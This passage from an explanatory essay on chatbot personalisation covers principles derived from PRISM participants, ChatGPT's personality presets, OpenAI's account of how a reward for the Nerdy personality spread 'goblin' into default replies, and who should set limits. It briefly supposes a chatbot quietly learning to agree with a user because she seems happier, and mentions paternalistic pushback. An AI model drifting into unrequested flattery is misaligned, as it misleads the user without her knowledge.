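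Bell and colleagues, who wrote the paper, therefore used people's stated reasons. A language model rewrote each reason as a general principle, software grouped the results, and the model summarised each group. As in the earlier method, the software kept the principles that best predicted people's choices. The researchers did much the same with the wishes that PRISM participants had written down before talking to any models. They took five principles from each source and compared these ten with a list derived from choices alone.

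| Test | Reasons and stated wishes | Choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for personal use (51 people) | 41 | 10 |
| Preferred for governing AI in the US (51 people; one tie) | 40 | 10 |
| General knowledge of a model trained on the list | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Replies to 100 hostile prompts that contained harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |

These results favour the first list, but they don't show that reasons are better evidence than choices. The first list also included PRISM participants' general wishes, which mention safety and fairness more often. All 70 comments that praised safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the first list, so the general wishes may explain most of its advantage. When another 50 people rated single principles without seeing the full lists, they showed no clear preference for either source. Bell and colleagues say their principles are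 only candidates, which developers should check with the people they are supposed to represent.

Custom instructions could go through the same process as the PRISM wishes, but a developer would have to remove copied text first. General wishes don't come with choices to predict, so the software ranks groups of them by how similar the wording is within each group. That is reasonable when everyone has written their own text, but 100 copies of the same clause from Absolute Mode would be perfectly similar and could rank first.

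### Offering common rules as settings

A setting saves people from writing a rule, without changing anyone else's chatbot. OpenAI began adding preset personalities to ChatGPT in August 2025. The early ones included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd (Axios, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*, 2025). That November, the company renamed Robot as Efficient and Listener as Friendly, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.1*, 2025). In December it added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each with the options more, less or default (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*).

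OpenAI said the revised presets reflect "what we've learned about how people naturally steer the model". That could include custom instructions, but the company didn't say so. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo explained the use of presets by citing company research, which found that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to open-ended options, while "power users" want something more detailed.

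The settings cover some of the rules people write better than others.

| What people write | Nearest ChatGPT setting |
|---|---|
| No emojis | Fewer emojis |
| Use headings, or don't | More or fewer headers and lists |
| Keep it short | Efficient |
| Stop gushing | Less warm, less enthusiastic |
| Correct me when I'm wrong | Perhaps Candid, which OpenAI calls "direct and encouraging" |
| Mark what is uncertain | None of these |
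| Ask me questions, or stop asking | None of these |

The last three rows are the most common requests about the chatbot's behaviour in the LessWrong tally. Companies may avoid offering settings for these because a chatbot can change its tone more reliably than its judgement. A menu option called "Tell me when I'm wrong" would also be awkward, since it implies that the chatbot won't do this by default.

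The presets are fairly mild, too. In OpenAI's sample replies about a rainy day, the Candid personality starts with "Rainy days are a gift if you use them right", which people who use Absolute Mode would dislike. The separate controls are more precise. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that turning down warmth makes a reply more emotionally neutral without making it shorter or less complete. This separates tone from content, which many shared prompts confuse.

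ChatGPT can also offer to save a preference when someone asks for a certain tone. This reaches people who would never open the settings, and it requires their agreement.

OpenAI made the default warmer in the same November release, saying it had heard from users that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to". Many of the people who post rules want less warmth, and they could now choose Efficient. If most users are more like the people in PRISM, who often asked for friendliness, it was sensible to make the default warmer and offer Efficient as an option.

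### The goblins

A setting can affect people who didn't choose it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit partly to the Nerdy personality setting. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was a reward signal OpenAI had designed to make the Nerdy personality playful. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this signal tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same problem without either word. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was on, but during training the words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Later training could spread the words further, because it reused some of the model's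 own replies as examples.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also tended to mention goblins. The company therefore gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction against them, the same sort of rule that users write about "delve".

This case shows how training for a minority's preference can change the default behavior for everyone, although no user had asked for goblins, so the company wasn't following custom instructions too closely. Goblins are easy to notice and count. If OpenAI trained a preset to be more agreeable and the default became somewhat more agreeable too, the company might take much longer to find out. A developer that trains a model on users' rules should therefore also test it with those rules switched off.

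### How far should personalisation go?

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Kirk and colleagues, who later created PRISM, classifies the benefits and risks of personalised language models. It proposes three tiers of restrictions and requirements, so that users could adjust a model within limits set by governments and companies. OpenAI's chain of command partly follows this approach, since users can change a model's tone but not its rules on weapons.

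Limits are harder to decide on when the user is the main person at risk. Simo argues that a chatbot shouldn't only tell people what they want to hear. She says that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would be a bad idea. She wants OpenAI to favour "long-term value over short-term satisfaction".

One reader replied that they wouldn't compare AI to a human relationship. They want consistency from tools and pushback from people, and said a model's pushback can become paternalistic when they are trying to get something done. This objection is fair for copyediting but weaker when someone asks whether to leave their job, because they are then consulting the chatbot much as they would a friend.

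Another reader does think of ChatGPT as something like a friend, and hoped OpenAI would lean towards "autonomy and adult agency". They said it had strengthened their relationships with people, since they had more patience when a friend couldn't be there at 3 a.m. They also warned that if careful companies refuse to provide this companionship, less scrupulous ones will. That is a good argument for keeping limits narrow, but it can't justify offering everything a customer might get elsewhere, such as a chatbot that affirms delusions.

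Much of the disagreement is about who should decide what is good for the user in the long run. A written rule helps because the user has at least stated what they want. OpenAI similarly requires an explicit instruction to change truthfulness or objectivity, because it doesn't want these to "quietly drift" as the model guesses at someone's wishes. A chatbot that slowly learns to agree with a user because she seems happier when it does is more worrying than one she has told to agree with her, since she may not know it has changed.

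### Obeying, offering and changing the default

The evidence a company needs depends on how many people a mistake would affect and whether they chose the behaviour.

| Use of a rule | Who bears the cost of a mistake | What the company should know first |
|---|---|---|
| Obey it for its author | Mainly the author, who can delete it | The author wants it, and it breaks no safety rule |
| Offer it as a setting | People who choose it, perhaps without understanding it | Other people want it, it does what its label says, it is safe for those likely to choose it, and it doesn't leak |
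| Make it the default | Everyone, including people who never open the settings | People who wrote no rules also want it or benefit from it, over weeks as well as in a first impression, and those who dislike it can change it |

OpenAI needed very little evidence to make ChatGPT obey a user's ban on em dashes. It would need more to add a dash setting, if only because every extra option makes the settings menu harder to use. Before removing dashes from everybody's replies, it should find out whether people who haven't written such a rule mind them.

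The company's own specification and the experiments on flattery already justify making the model less flattering, so the company doesn't need custom instructions for that. Users' rules can help it find where the model still falls short of the specification, but they can't show how much warmth to keep, because people who like warmth rarely write rules about it.

Erik's rule against reassurance should stop at an earlier stage. ChatGPT can reasonably obey it for Erik. Before offering it as a setting for people with OCD, OpenAI should have clinicians test whether it helps and how often it backfires. Making it the default would be a mistake even if those tests went well, because a nursing student who asks whether HIV can survive on metal should get an answer.
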